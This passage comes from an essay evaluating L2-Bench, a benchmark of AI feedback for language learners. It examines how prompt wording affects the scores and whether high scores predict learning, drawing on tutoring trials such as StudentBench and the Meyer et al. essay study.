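| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 97% | 26% |
| **GPT-4o** | 97% | 11% |

L2-Bench tested only one of these models, Gemini 3 Flash, so nobody can yet correlate the two sets of scores. Testing the other five on L2-Bench would not help much with grammar, because the models' grammar scores all fall between 97% and 100% and vary too little to compare with another test. The terminology scores vary much more, but they come from five sentences about tomatoes and the pigment lycopene, and a model can explain verb tenses well without knowing the word "carotenoid".

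The study is more useful for showing what a feedback score can miss. A benchmark of common grammatical errors would rank GPT-4o level with Claude Opus 4.6, even though GPT-4o would not correct a student who used the lay phrase "heart and blood vessel diseases" in a scientific report.

Prompt wording also had a large effect. When the prompt included the subject and a request for scientific terms, GPT-4o's score rose from 4 of 18 terms to 17. (The paper gives the starting score as 2 of 19, 4 of 18 and 4 of 19 in different places, but the improvement is large in every case.) Šekrst and Kovačić point out that an instructor who knew the field wrote the better prompt. The score therefore partly reflects a teacher's knowledge, and a student who pastes in a sentence without context may get much worse feedback from the same model. Any comparison with L2-Bench would have to use equally detailed prompts,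 or a difference in prompts could look like a difference in ability.

### Whether better scores mean more learning

The most persuasive evidence would be that learners learn more from models with higher scores. It would address both what Kane calls extrapolation and part of what Messick meant by consequences. *L2-Bench* cites one relevant trial, in which Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave some of 459 secondary school students feedback from a language model on their English essays. Those students revised their essays better than students who received no feedback. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile.

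This shows that the feedback was usable, but a student can improve an essay by following instructions and still make the same mistakes in the next one. Because the comparison was with no feedback, it also cannot show whether a model with a higher benchmark score would have helped more.

The evidence is limited in other subjects too. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) found that many studies of AI tutors evaluate teaching quality, but far fewer measure learning, and even fewer check whether it lasts or transfers to new problems. They conclude that AI tutors can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured, how engaged the learners are and how researchers measure the result.

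*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a large trial, both rated teaching materials and measured learning. It gave 2,383 people an hour of preparation for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. Most worked with one of 13 AI tutors, and others had a human tutor on a video call or watched unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points compared with the videos. The average gain was within 0.6 points of the gain from human tutoring, close enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence.

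In a separate study, 51 human tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, much as L2-Bench's practitioners compared replies. Some models that did poorly in the study's ratings of teaching still produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that speed helped. In the mathematics section, students of faster tutors sent more messages, students who sent more messages solved more practice problems, and those who solved more problems learned more. L2-Bench scores finished replies, so its scores would not reflect any benefit from speed.

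The results differed by subject, even though the sessions had the same format and length. In the verbal section, which is closer to language teaching, the links between speed, practice and learning were not significant. Human and AI tutors were equivalent in mathematics but not in the verbal section, where human tutors averaged higher in all three areas tested. A school could not safely apply the mathematics result to its English classes, and results from GRE candidates who already read English well are a poor guide to how beginners would do.

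The trial has other limits. Handshake AI, a company whose platform supplied the students, ran and funded it. The trial measured learning only immediately after the session. The researchers also excluded 186 AI sessions in which students took little part, about 8% of the total. If those students would have learned less, excluding them inflates the AI tutors' results.

Other trials show how much the setting can matter. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), 148 university students got access to an AI tutor at different points in a mathematics course. Students with earlier access did better on homework but not on exams. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, pupils with an AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors, but an expert checked every message before it was sent. A model's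 benchmark score would be the same in both settings, so a school cannot use it to predict which result to expect.

Linking scores to learning would take a very large trial. StudentBench had about 165 sessions per AI tutor, so the margin of error for the difference between two tutors is roughly 3.5 percentage points. That is more than half the benefit of AI tutoring. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would take about 4,200 students per tutor.

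Researchers could more easily detect a difference in learning by comparing models whose scores are far apart. They could randomly assign learners of English to GPT 5.4 or Qwen3 32B, which differ by 18 points on L2-Bench, and test the learners' writing two months later without AI. If both groups improved equally, the score would be a poor guide for schools. If the GPT 5.4 group did better, the cause might still be the model's speed or general capability. A second trial could test L2-Bench's feedback criteria directly by giving every learner GPT 5.4 and instructing it to follow the criteria with only half of them.

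### Claiming only task quality

The L2-Bench team could reply that it isn't responsible for any of this, because it left learning outcomes out of the benchmark's scope. Its paper also points out that learning is uneven and that good teaching may show its effects only much later. Judging lesson plans by test results would add a lot of noise, because students' tiredness or determination can affect the results regardless of a plan's quality. Much of a teacher's work, such as writing a course outline, is also too far removed from any one learner's progress for a trial to detect its effect.

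This is a good argument, so the lack of a link to learning would not by itself invalidate the benchmark. Finding out which model writes lesson plans that experienced teachers approve of does not require a trial with learners.

The argument is weaker for feedback. L2-Bench's criterion that explanations be usable by the learner is already a prediction about learners. If learners could not use the explanations that pass, the judge would be wrong about task quality as well as about learning. The team also offers the benchmark as a basis for decisions about adopting AI in education, and schools usually adopt a tutor because they expect their students to learn more.

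The right evidence depends on the task. For feedback, researchers could check whether learners can correct a similar mistake in a new sentence the following week. For lesson plans, they could measure how much teachers change a plan before using it, and whether high-scoring plans need fewer changes.
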